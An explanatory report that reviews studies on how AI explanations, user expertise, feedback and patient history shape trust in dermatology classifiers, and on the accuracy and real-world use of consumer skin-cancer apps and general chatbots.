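Explanations that improved people's performance more when the AI was right also worsened it more when the AI was wrong. Text explanations had the best overall results only because the AI was right five times out of six.

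The difference between text explanations and the bare prediction after wrong advice could be due to chance (p = 0.108), partly because each person saw only two wrong predictions. But text also widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice, from 23.2 points with the bare prediction to 34.5, and that increase is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.03).

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, points out that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them. This is partly because people were right on about 70% of images unaided, so per 100 images they had 30 mistakes to correct and 70 right answers to lose. If the images the AI got wrong were no harder than the rest, people who saw text corrected roughly 45% of their mistakes after right advice and gave up 30% of their right answers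 after wrong advice, compared with about 29% and 21% for people who saw only the prediction. Text therefore made people more willing to change their answers whether the advice was right or wrong. If the images with wrong advice were harder, as they were in Küper's study, the two shares would be closer together and people would look even worse at judging the advice.

Compared with the bare prediction, text explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so they help overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This threshold assumes people would follow a less accurate classifier just as readily. A classifier's accuracy can fall to that level on images unlike its training data, and its explanations would read just as well as before.

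People also failed to discount poor text explanations. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, text still raised accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did, and by about 11 points more than heat maps. Relying on the text helped here because the AI was right, but the result suggests that people were responding to something other than the quality of the reasons. Xu and colleagues think that a fluent account feels like understanding, whereas readers have to interpret a heat map or a set of pictures themselves. When the AI was wrong, text also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

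AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the gain was on moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change. The AI mostly stopped people from mistaking moles for melanomas, which could spare them worry and appointments but wouldn't help them find more cancers.

The text might have done less harm with a different prompt, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have encouraged a confident tone. They also used GPT-4V, which is now an old model, and didn't test text that included reasons to doubt the label.

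### Doctors with few right answers to lose

The 153 physicians had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases, mainly eczema, pityriasis rosea (a common, harmless rash), Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, and typed in up to three diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

Wrong AI advice changed the accuracy of the physicians' leading diagnosis by only about 0 to 2 points, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. In Zewe's report, lead author Orson Xu says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion.

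This result is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. Without AI, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. If their unaided accuracy was similar on the images with wrong advice, that advice could have lowered it by at most about 11.5 points, even if they had copied every mistake. Physicians who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their accuracy. The UK family doctors whom Micocci and colleagues tested were more accurate without AI, and wrong output cut their correct diagnoses by about half.

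The physicians also made limited use of the AI's correct advice. With the AI's help, the right disease was their leading diagnosis for about 33% of images and appeared somewhere on their list for about 60%. They would have reached about 79% by copying the AI. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow it.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for age, experience and other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points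 lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

This comparison is fairer because everyone did the same task, and it supports the idea that knowledge protects people from the AI's mistakes. However, the definition of deference includes people who were wrong without following the AI. A student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and typed in a different wrong one would count as deferential. The same flaw affects another finding, that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among lay people, unaided accuracy was 65.8% for the deferential group and 72.5% for the others. People who are bad at the task will more often make mistakes on both of the images the AI got wrong, whether or not they defer to it.

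The physicians gained most from seeing the AI's prediction alone, which raised the accuracy of their leading diagnosis by 25.8 points. They gained least with text explanations, which raised it by 17.7 points, though this difference could be due to chance. Their confidence rose significantly only with heat maps or text explanations, neither of which made them more accurate than the prediction alone did.

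Text explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own accuracy. Among physicians who saw them, the more confident ones also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), even when the AI was wrong. A doctor whose confidence matches their accuracy knows better when to ask a colleague. But only about a quarter of the 153 physicians saw text, so the finding needs repeating.

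### More trust among dermatologists

Chanda and colleagues tested their tool, which explains its diagnoses using named features, on 116 clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and moles first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
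| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis alone clearly improved the clinicians' accuracy. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. With explanations, the clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often, including when it was wrong. Their agreement with wrong predictions rose by 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The interval makes a large fall unlikely, so explanations probably didn't help these clinicians reject many more of the AI's mistakes, and may have led them to accept more.

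Explanations slightly raised trust and confidence, which the clinicians rated from 1 to 10 for each image. Average trust rose from about 6.7 to 6.95 and average confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, increases of about 4% each. The reported increases are larger, at 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence, presumably because they average the percentage change on each image. That method exaggerates increases, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%.

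The added trust also wasn't concentrated on the predictions most likely to be correct. In the last phase, the screen showed the AI's confidence, which the researchers had corrected with temperature scaling, but average trust was 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain. Trust depended much more on whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.6 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't. For melanomas, clinicians also trusted the AI somewhat more when it listed the features they had chosen themselves. Such ratings mostly show that people trust a tool when its output matches their own judgment, which does little to help them catch mistakes they share with it.

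### A small gain in accuracy

A later experiment did find an improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.013). The gain amounts to less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

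The improved tool showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier one listed every feature it detected. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, so they could concentrate on the diagnosis. Either change might be why the explanations helped this time.

Practice might also have affected the results, because every dermatologist saw the explanations in the second phase, on images they had already diagnosed. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, but the studies they cite are about radiology. A trial that showed explanations first to half of the dermatologists would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

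Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors. The classifier outscored the dermatologists, with 86.5% on the researchers' main test set, so agreeing with it more often would have raised their accuracy. In the readings with usable eye-tracking data, disagreements with the classifier fell from 109 to 95 out of 753.

The newer tool has a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly, so it can learn from images without marked features. This improved its accuracy on new images, but the listed features no longer determine the diagnosis. A dermatologist who found that a listed feature was wrong would have less reason to doubt the diagnosis than with the earlier tool.

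The two studies also differ on who benefits from explanations. In the earlier one, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more, and those who rarely used dermoscopy did worse with explanations. The later one found no link between benefit and years of experience. The terms a tool uses for features may mean little to clinicians who don't use them, but years in the job are a poor measure of whether someone uses them.

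### Does it help to commit to a diagnosis first?

Having people record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's can also help them catch mistakes. They can't notice a disagreement if they have no opinion of their own, and disagreement seems to prompt a closer look. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists' eyes paused on an image 14.2 times on average when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 19.6 times when they didn't, though harder lesions could cause both the disagreement and the extra pauses. An independent diagnosis also helps because people and classifiers make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better when signs of disease were subtle, while people tended to do better when the signs were unusual or the image contained something unexpected.

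Their experiment compared participants who saw the AI's answer first with participants who gave their own diagnosis first. Those who saw the AI's answer first gave a diagnosis with it on screen, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 7 to 10 percentage points higher in this group, depending on the explanation. None of the four differences was statistically significant on its own, but all were in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation than the separate tests suggest. Among physicians, the difference was largest with text explanations (19 points before adjustment, 12 after), and there was no difference when the AI gave only its prediction. The physicians' results could all be due to chance.

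Final accuracy was almost the same whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer, for both lay people and physicians. The researchers call their results "clear evidence" for answering first, which is too strong. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out a benefit, because the gains and losses from deferring to the AI can cancel out. But at best, answering first should reduce how often people copy the AI's mistakes, without increasing overall accuracy.

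Answering first also did little to protect lay people from persuasive text. The 21-point fall in accuracy after wrong advice occurred among people who had already given an answer.

Asking doctors to answer before they see the AI's diagnosis also has drawbacks. They spend time making and recording a judgement that the AI may make unnecessary. At 20 seconds per lesion, a dermatologist who reviews 90 lesions a day loses half an hour. Doctors may also defend a diagnosis once they have recorded it. Küper's dermatologists all answered first, and they corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The study had no group that saw the AI first, so it can't show whether answering first made them less willing to change their minds. For users who are nearly always wrong on their own, like the physicians who faced unfamiliar rashes, a first answer provides little to check the AI against.

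One way to reduce these problems is a design Zewe describes, in which the doctor gives a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. Doctors may find it easier to add to their first answer than to accept a contradiction.

A recorded first answer also lets a clinic decide which cases need a second person. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for another human opinion when the AI's advice substantially changes a user's assessment. In Küper's study, advice changed whether the answer was right in only about 4% of decisions, so this would add little work. A colleague could correct cases in which dermatologists had abandoned a right answer, but would not see the far more numerous cases in which they kept a wrong answer against right advice. To catch those, the clinic would need a second opinion whenever doctor and AI disagreed, which happened for more than a third of all lesions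 in that study.

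## How does a user's history change the trust that is warranted?

A user's history with a classifier can justify more trust or less. A dermatologist who notes each disagreement with the classifier, and later finds out which was right, gradually learns when to trust it. A patient's medical history matters too, because the same "benign" result leaves a higher risk of cancer in someone whose lesion was more likely to be cancer beforehand.

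### Fifteen cases with a melanoma tool

Ventura and colleagues designed their study of 418 UK adults to separate what people hear about a tool from what they see it do. They randomly assigned each person to one of five introductions and one of five sets of 15 lesions. One introduction had no example predictions. Three others showed two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. People given the fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction a lot. Each set included at least one missed melanoma, one false alarm and one very confident mistake, but the tool did better on some sets than on others.

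The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's trust ratings and the tool's performance. They defined performance in six ways, including accuracy and the share of melanomas caught. On average, the set of lesions explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched performance, and the introduction explained about another 3%.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that hands-on experience mattered most, but much of the 31% of variation in calibration that the lesion sets explained may come from how calibration is calculated. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 out of 100 is perfectly calibrated if the tool is right on 70% of their lesions, and off by 20 points if it is right on 50%. The set of lesions would then explain the difference in calibration, even though the person's ratings never changed. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation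 in the trust ratings, so people probably responded only slightly to how well the tool was doing.

Calibration didn't detectably improve over the 15 lesions, despite a bonus for accurately estimating the tool's performance. Average trust fell by about 3 points out of 100, but the decline was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the introductions. They couldn't reliably model how calibration itself changed, so they can't rule out some improvement. But participants never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

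### Telling people about the limits

The warning about distorted photographs didn't make people more wary. Average trust was 73 out of 100 in the group that received it and 67 in the group that saw no examples. The group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning did not differ significantly from either, so the warning itself may have had little effect. Whether the warning affected calibration depends on how performance is defined, since the warned group and the group without examples differed significantly under only three of the six definitions.

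Longer training may not be enough either, because doctors can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's normal suggestions, and the others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

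### Why a short run of cases misleads

Even with the true diagnoses, 15 lesions would be too few to judge a tool. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, the chance that its first five answers are all right is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If a classifier is right 80% of the time, about a third of new users will see no mistakes in their first five cases, while about a quarter will see at least two. Both groups have the same tool and should trust it equally. After 15 cases, nine users in ten will have seen between 10 and 14 right answers, which correspond to accuracies from 67% to 93%. Estimating the accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 cases with known diagnoses.

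It takes far longer to learn how often the tool misses melanomas. If 1 lesion in 100 is a melanoma, 250 cases will include only two or three on average. A tool that misses one melanoma in five would catch both of two melanomas 64% of the time. A family doctor could easily use such a tool for a year without seeing it miss one, so published studies deserve much more weight than personal experience on this point.

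### Good and bad starts

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested what happens when a tool begins with a run of correct suggestions. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, and a supposed AI suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

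| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had some reason to trust the tool, because it got its first ten answers right. It was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms, and a tool that accurate would get its first ten answers right only about 3% of the time. The researchers had arranged an unrepresentative start, like a sales demonstration on easy cases. Every radiologist had the same start, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the later errors. Sánchez adds that the tool made errors far more often than tools in clinical use do, and that no patient's care was at stake.

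Dratsch suggests several safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), including showing the AI's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment didn't test these safeguards.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people the same 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, with labels and heat maps from a simulated classifier. Only 19 of the labels were right. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it.

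The trained participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the mistakes appeared. Those who saw the mistakes first began with low trust and barely raised it, though the classifier made no mistakes at the end. One of them noticed the improvement but had already given up on the classifier because its early errors were "too scandalous". By the end, both groups had seen the same 40 labels, so the order alone should not have changed their estimates of the classifier's overall accuracy.

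Whether the classifier's errors came early or late made no significant difference to novices. They overestimated its accuracy either way, probably because they couldn't recognise many of the errors. If so, a dermatologist might abandon a good tool after an early error that a patient wouldn't notice.

Confident mistakes seem to do lasting damage to users' trust. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five such mistakes lowered trust over later interactions. When the tool's confidence was unreliable for only one type of input, people lost trust in it for that type. After several confident errors on scaly patches, a dermatologist who reacted this way would stop relying on the classifier for them but still use it for moles.

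A single mistake justifies only a small loss of trust, since a tool with 80% accuracy should make about one mistake in every five cases. Yet in the prediction tasks of *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people trusted the AI less after relying on it had made their answer worse, and their next answer tended to be less accurate. Over longer periods, seeing the outcomes generally raised both trust and performance.

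### Learning depends on seeing the right answer

People may learn almost nothing from a tool's record unless they see the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which a chatbot argued for right or wrong answers to questions about science, logic and probability. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the chatbot's answer 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, they accepted its answer 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong.

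Feedback protected users only partly. In one experiment with feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students on a fifth question, which the researchers had chosen because the students were unsure of the answer. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be persuasive, so a classifier that only displays a label may be easier to resist.

With practice, people can learn to correct for a tool's misleading confidence percentages. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. They saw the AI's confidence each time and found out immediately whether their judgement was correct. With an overconfident AI, their judgements were right 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, accuracy rose from 62% to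 88%.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI's confidence is *c*, the person believes that its answer is right with probability *v*:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give its stated confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to how wrong the person's belief was:

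$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b(g-v), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

*g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the two *α*s set how fast the user learns. Participants began with an average *b* of about 0.60 and *w* of about 0.69, so they took a confidence of 84% to mean an 85% chance that the AI was right. If that answer proves wrong and both *α*s are 0.1, they take the next 84% to mean a chance of about 81%.

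A doctor can't make this correction without *g*, and in dermatology doctors often get it only for flagged lesions. In the earlier example of 100 lesions, doctors who biopsied only the 29 flagged ones would find 11 melanomas. The classifier would seem to be right 38% of the time, although it was right on 81 of the 100 lesions, and the one melanoma it missed wouldn't appear in the record. Doctors would learn from this experience to distrust flags, but it would give them no reason to doubt a "benign" result.

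Prompt feedback on every case might not solve the problem. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases, each with an AI recommendation. The recommendation was wrong in 11 cases, and after each decision participants learned whether it had been correct. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six correct ones, if unrecorded answers count as rejections.

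In a small pilot, the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations didn't clearly widen as the cases went on. Trust fell over time in one series of cases but not in the other. Most participants were nurses judging diagnoses they might not make in their usual work, so dermatologists might learn faster. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. People may not change their stated beliefs, may change them too little, or may change them without changing how much they rely on the AI.

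### When long use changes the user

Long use can also weaken the skills that doctors need to check a tool. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI.

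Other changes could explain the drop, such as a different mix of patients or the time of year. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention, or whether any loss would last. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after routine AI use, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in dermatology.

If it does, users could become worse at catching a tool's mistakes as they come to depend on it more. Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 100 skin cancers, and a dermatologist who examines every lesion recognises 6 of those 10. If the dermatologist then recognises a fifth fewer, roughly the relative drop in the colonoscopy study, both will miss about 5 cancers instead of 4, even though the classifier's own accuracy hasn't changed.

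*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on AI, from two other risks. "Never-skilling" is when beginners fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. "Mis-skilling" is learning bad habits from the AI's mistakes. One melanographer whom Partridge and colleagues interviewed was cautious with AI for fear of deskilling and asked, "What if tomorrow we stopped using it?"

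### The same "benign" result in two patients

A patient's medical history changes what a result means even if the classifier is equally accurate for everyone. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity gives a "benign" result to 10% of cancers and 80% of harmless lesions. A "benign" result therefore divides the odds of cancer by eight, whatever they were before. The table applies this to 10,000 lesions at each of two levels of prior risk, the chance of cancer before the classifier is used.

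| | Prior risk 1% | Prior risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cancers labelled benign | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless lesions labelled benign | 7,920 | 7,200 |
| Risk left after a "benign" result | 0.13% (1 in 793) | 1.4% (1 in 73) |

Both remaining risks are below the UK's 3% threshold for urgent referral. But the patient who started at 10% still has about 11 times the other patient's risk, and more reason to have the lesion checked again.

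The prior risk has to be the lesion's, not the patient's overall risk. Someone with more than five atypical moles has about ten times the melanoma risk of someone with none, but may also have many more moles. If they have five times as many moles in total, the average risk per mole is about twice as high. The estimate should be higher for a mole that has recently changed.

A patient's age can determine whether a result crosses the referral threshold. The earlier figures of one melanoma per 66 biopsies at ages 40 to 59 and one per 682 under 20 can serve as rough prior risks. With these priors, a "malignant" result from the same classifier means a 6.5% chance of melanoma in the older group and 0.7% in the younger. This assumes that the classifier is equally accurate in both groups, which is hard to check when most test patients are older. In the hospital study of DERM by Earnshaw and colleagues,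 the average age was 55 for women and 62 for men.

### Can the tool take the history into account?

A classifier that receives only one image can't adjust for an earlier melanoma or for a lesion's growth since last year. Some research models combine images with patient details, but there is little evidence that this helps. PanDerm did worse in the French dermoscopy test when it was given patient details as well, but the researchers added ordinary photographs at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether the details themselves helped.

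Another approach is to compare a mole with the patient's other moles. One that looks unlike the rest, known as an "ugly duckling", is more suspicious. *Automatized self-supervised learning for skin lesion screening* describes a tool that makes this comparison, tested on images of 11 patients. Of the ugly ducklings that dermatologists picked without help, 80% to 84% were also among the tool's top ten for that patient. When they could see the tool's choices, the overlap rose to 92% to 98%. These figures measure agreement with the tool, not whether it helps dermatologists find more melanomas.

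If a tool already uses a patient's history, a doctor who adjusts its percentage for the same history counts that history twice. Doctors can also count a mole's appearance twice. If a doctor puts the prior risk at 10% because a mole is dark and uneven, and the classifier flags it for the same reason, the flag raises the risk less than Bayes' rule suggests.

Repeated "benign" results can be just as misleading, because a classifier that mistakes a melanoma for a mole will probably make the same mistake on a second, similar photograph. Two independent results would lower a 10% risk to about 0.17%, but if the errors repeat in this way, the risk stays close to the 1.4% it reached after the first result.

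## Can patients rely on skin-checking apps and chatbots?

Someone who checks a mole with a phone usually has no training and no colleague to ask. If the app wrongly labels a melanoma benign, the only remaining safeguard is that the person sees a doctor anyway.

### Ten apps from the app stores

On 1 December 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a test of ten skin cancer apps that anyone could download. None was accurate enough at both flagging worrying lesions and recognizing harmless ones, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026).

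International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* (2026) reports that the researchers, led by a team at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for terms related to skin cancer. They then uploaded clinic photographs of 193 lesions to each app. Biopsies had shown that 110 were benign and 83 were precancerous or cancerous, including 20 melanomas. The targets were to flag at least 90% of the precancerous or cancerous lesions and clear at least 80% of the benign ones.

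The table shows the range across the ten apps. The percentages come from Гоменюк (2026), *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, and the lesion counts follow from them.

| | Lowest app | Highest app |
|---|---|---|
| Precancers and cancers flagged | 42.2% (35 of 83) | 96.4% (80 of 83) |
| Melanomas flagged | 0% (0 of 20) | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Benign lesions cleared | 0% (0 of 110) | 80% (88 of 110) |

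Two apps reached the first target, but only because they flagged nearly every photograph. One app reached the second target, and none reached both.

Two apps caught all 20 melanomas, but each cleared at most 15% of the benign lesions and so raised at least 94 false alarms. An app that flagged 95% of photographs at random would catch all 20 melanomas about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). When an app flags almost everything, catching every melanoma is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise melanoma.

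At least one app cleared none of the benign lesions. No app flagged more than 80 of the 83 precancers and cancers, so this one must have either cleared or failed to assess at least three of them. If it cleared any, every reassuring answer it gave was wrong.

Another app missed all 20 melanomas. No app labeled more than 80% of the benign lesions "benign", so this one gave that result to a larger share of melanomas than of harmless lesions. A "benign" result from it was, if anything, a reason to be slightly more worried about melanoma. Twenty melanomas is a small sample, but even allowing for chance, the app probably detects no more than about one in six.

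The researchers didn't name the apps, so users can't tell whether they have this one. The market also changes quickly. Sixteen apps originally qualified for the study, and six had disappeared by April 2026.

### What clinic photographs show about home use

A doctor had found every lesion in the study suspicious enough to biopsy. The benign ones were therefore harder to identify as benign than the ordinary moles people photograph at home. The apps might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary moles, as DERM did on lesions that dermatologists hadn't biopsied.

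The apps might also miss more cancers at home than they did in the study. Trained staff took the study's photographs, probably in better conditions than most patients have at home. The study couldn't include melanomas that no doctor had suspected, which may be the hardest to recognise. It had few patients with darker skin, so it can't show how well the apps work for them.

It also could not test whether people photograph the right lesion. In *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population*, an interview study, family doctors and dermatologists doubted that lay people can tell which lesions are suspicious. One dermatologist's biggest concern was that nobody examines the rest of the skin. For example, a man who checks an itchy mole on his arm could get a correct "benign" result but have a melanoma on his back that he hasn't noticed.

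Cancer is also much rarer among the lesions people check at home than among those in the study, where 43% were precancerous or cancerous. Even an app that met both targets could therefore be wrong nearly every time it flagged a lesion at home.

A "benign" result from a weak app offers little reassurance if the lesion was already suspicious. Suppose the app that flagged 42% of precancers and cancers also correctly classified 80% of benign lesions, the highest figure for any app in the study. A "benign" result would then lower a 10% risk only to about 7%, more than twice the level at which UK family doctors should make an urgent referral.

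Earlier studies had similar weaknesses. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a review of nine studies published up to April 2019, found that clinicians rather than users had chosen and photographed the lesions. Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* reports that SkinVision, the app with the best results in that review, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% in two studies that together included only 61 cancers. Another review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk.

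An app can be useful for rashes and still be poor at detecting cancer. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a test in India of the consumer app Aysa. Across 12 types of skin disease, the app's top three suggestions included the right condition 86.1% of the time, but its top sensitivity for malignant tumours was 10%. A patient whose eczema it identified correctly would therefore have no good reason to trust it to assess a changing mole.

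### Asking a chatbot

Patients can also send a photograph of a mole to a general-purpose chatbot. In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable models available at the time, on 200 biopsied lesions from a public dataset. For each lesion, the models received an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image, then chose one of six diagnoses or answered "unsure".

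Lynch compared them with Inception v3, a neural network design that Google published in 2015. The network was originally trained on everyday photographs, and Lynch trained it further on 68,011 skin images, which took about 20 minutes.

| Correct first diagnosis | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
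| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All lesions (200) | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

The overall gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 200 lesions. But the chatbots' errors were systematic, because each chatbot overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed basal cell carcinoma 75 times when only 25 lesions were basal cell carcinomas, and Claude Fable 5.1 diagnosed actinic keratosis 53 times when only 20 lesions were actinic keratoses.

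For a patient with melanoma, GPT-6 Astra's first diagnosis may have been safer than the network's, even though it identified fewer melanomas correctly. It classified 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, so at least 22 were diagnosed as some type of cancer. The network classified 14 as a mole or a seborrhoeic keratosis, so at most 16 received a diagnosis that would need treatment. However, Lynch asked the chatbots separately whether each lesion could be discharged, and their answers may differ from what their diagnoses imply.

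The comparison favoured the network in some ways. Its extra training used images from the ISIC archive, and the same organisation released the test dataset. Lynch removed the test lesions and all other photographs of those patients from the training data, but the remaining images may still have resembled the test images. The chatbots received one prompt at default settings, and better instructions might have helped them. The result is good evidence that specialised training matters, but weaker evidence of how well the network would perform in a new clinic.

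The test doesn't closely match home use either. Most people have no dermoscopic image to upload, so a chatbot would have less information. But they could describe how the mole had changed or ask follow-up questions, which Lynch's test didn't allow. Half of the test lesions were precancerous or cancerous, and every benign one had worried someone enough to have it biopsied.

A chatbot's confidence is also a poor guide to when its answer needs checking. GPT-6 Astra gave 95% confidence when it misdiagnosed one melanoma as a basal cell carcinoma, and in earlier tests chatbots' confidence ratings hardly varied between easy and hard cases. Fluent answers may add to the problem, since lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment readily followed persuasive text when it was wrong.

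### What people do after the result

The largest record of what people do after using a skin-checking app comes from the Netherlands, where a health insurer offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults in 2019. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared a year of insurance claims for 18,960 people who used the app with those for 56,880 similar people who didn't.

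| People with at least one claim | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Precancer or cancer | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Mole or other benign growth | 5.9% | 1.7% |

Per 1,000 people, 14 more app users than non-users had a claim for precancer or cancer, and 42 more had one for a benign growth. The extra care cost about €2,567 for each additional precancer or cancer found, of which €1,843 was for benign growths.

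Dermatologists remotely checked the app's ratings for these users, lowering 33.8% of the high-risk ratings and raising 2.8% of the low-risk ones. Without these checks, the app would probably have sent more people to the doctor unnecessarily.

Some people with reassuring results still saw a doctor. Among users whose ratings were all low-risk, 3.5% had a claim for a mole or other benign growth, compared with 1.7% of similar non-users. They may not have believed the app, or they may already have been more worried about their skin than non-users, which is plausible because people chose for themselves whether to use the app.

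Low-risk users were also no less likely than similar non-users to have a claim for skin cancer (2.8% against 2.6%). Of the 773 app users with such a claim, 331 had received only low-risk ratings. The claims don't identify the lesion, so we can't tell how many of these cancers the app missed, and many may have been on skin that nobody photographed. Still, the figure shows why a low-risk rating for one mole shouldn't be taken to mean that a person has no skin cancer. The claims also cover only diagnosed cancers, so they leave out people with an undiagnosed cancer who didn't see a doctor because the app had reassured them.

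What people did after a high-risk rating is harder to establish. Of the 7,041 users who received at least one, about 9% had a claim for precancer or cancer and 10% had one for a benign growth. At least four in five had neither, which doesn't show that they ignored the rating. The group included people whose rating a dermatologist had lowered, and others may have visited a family doctor who found nothing to treat. The researchers had no detailed records of skin cancer care from family doctors.

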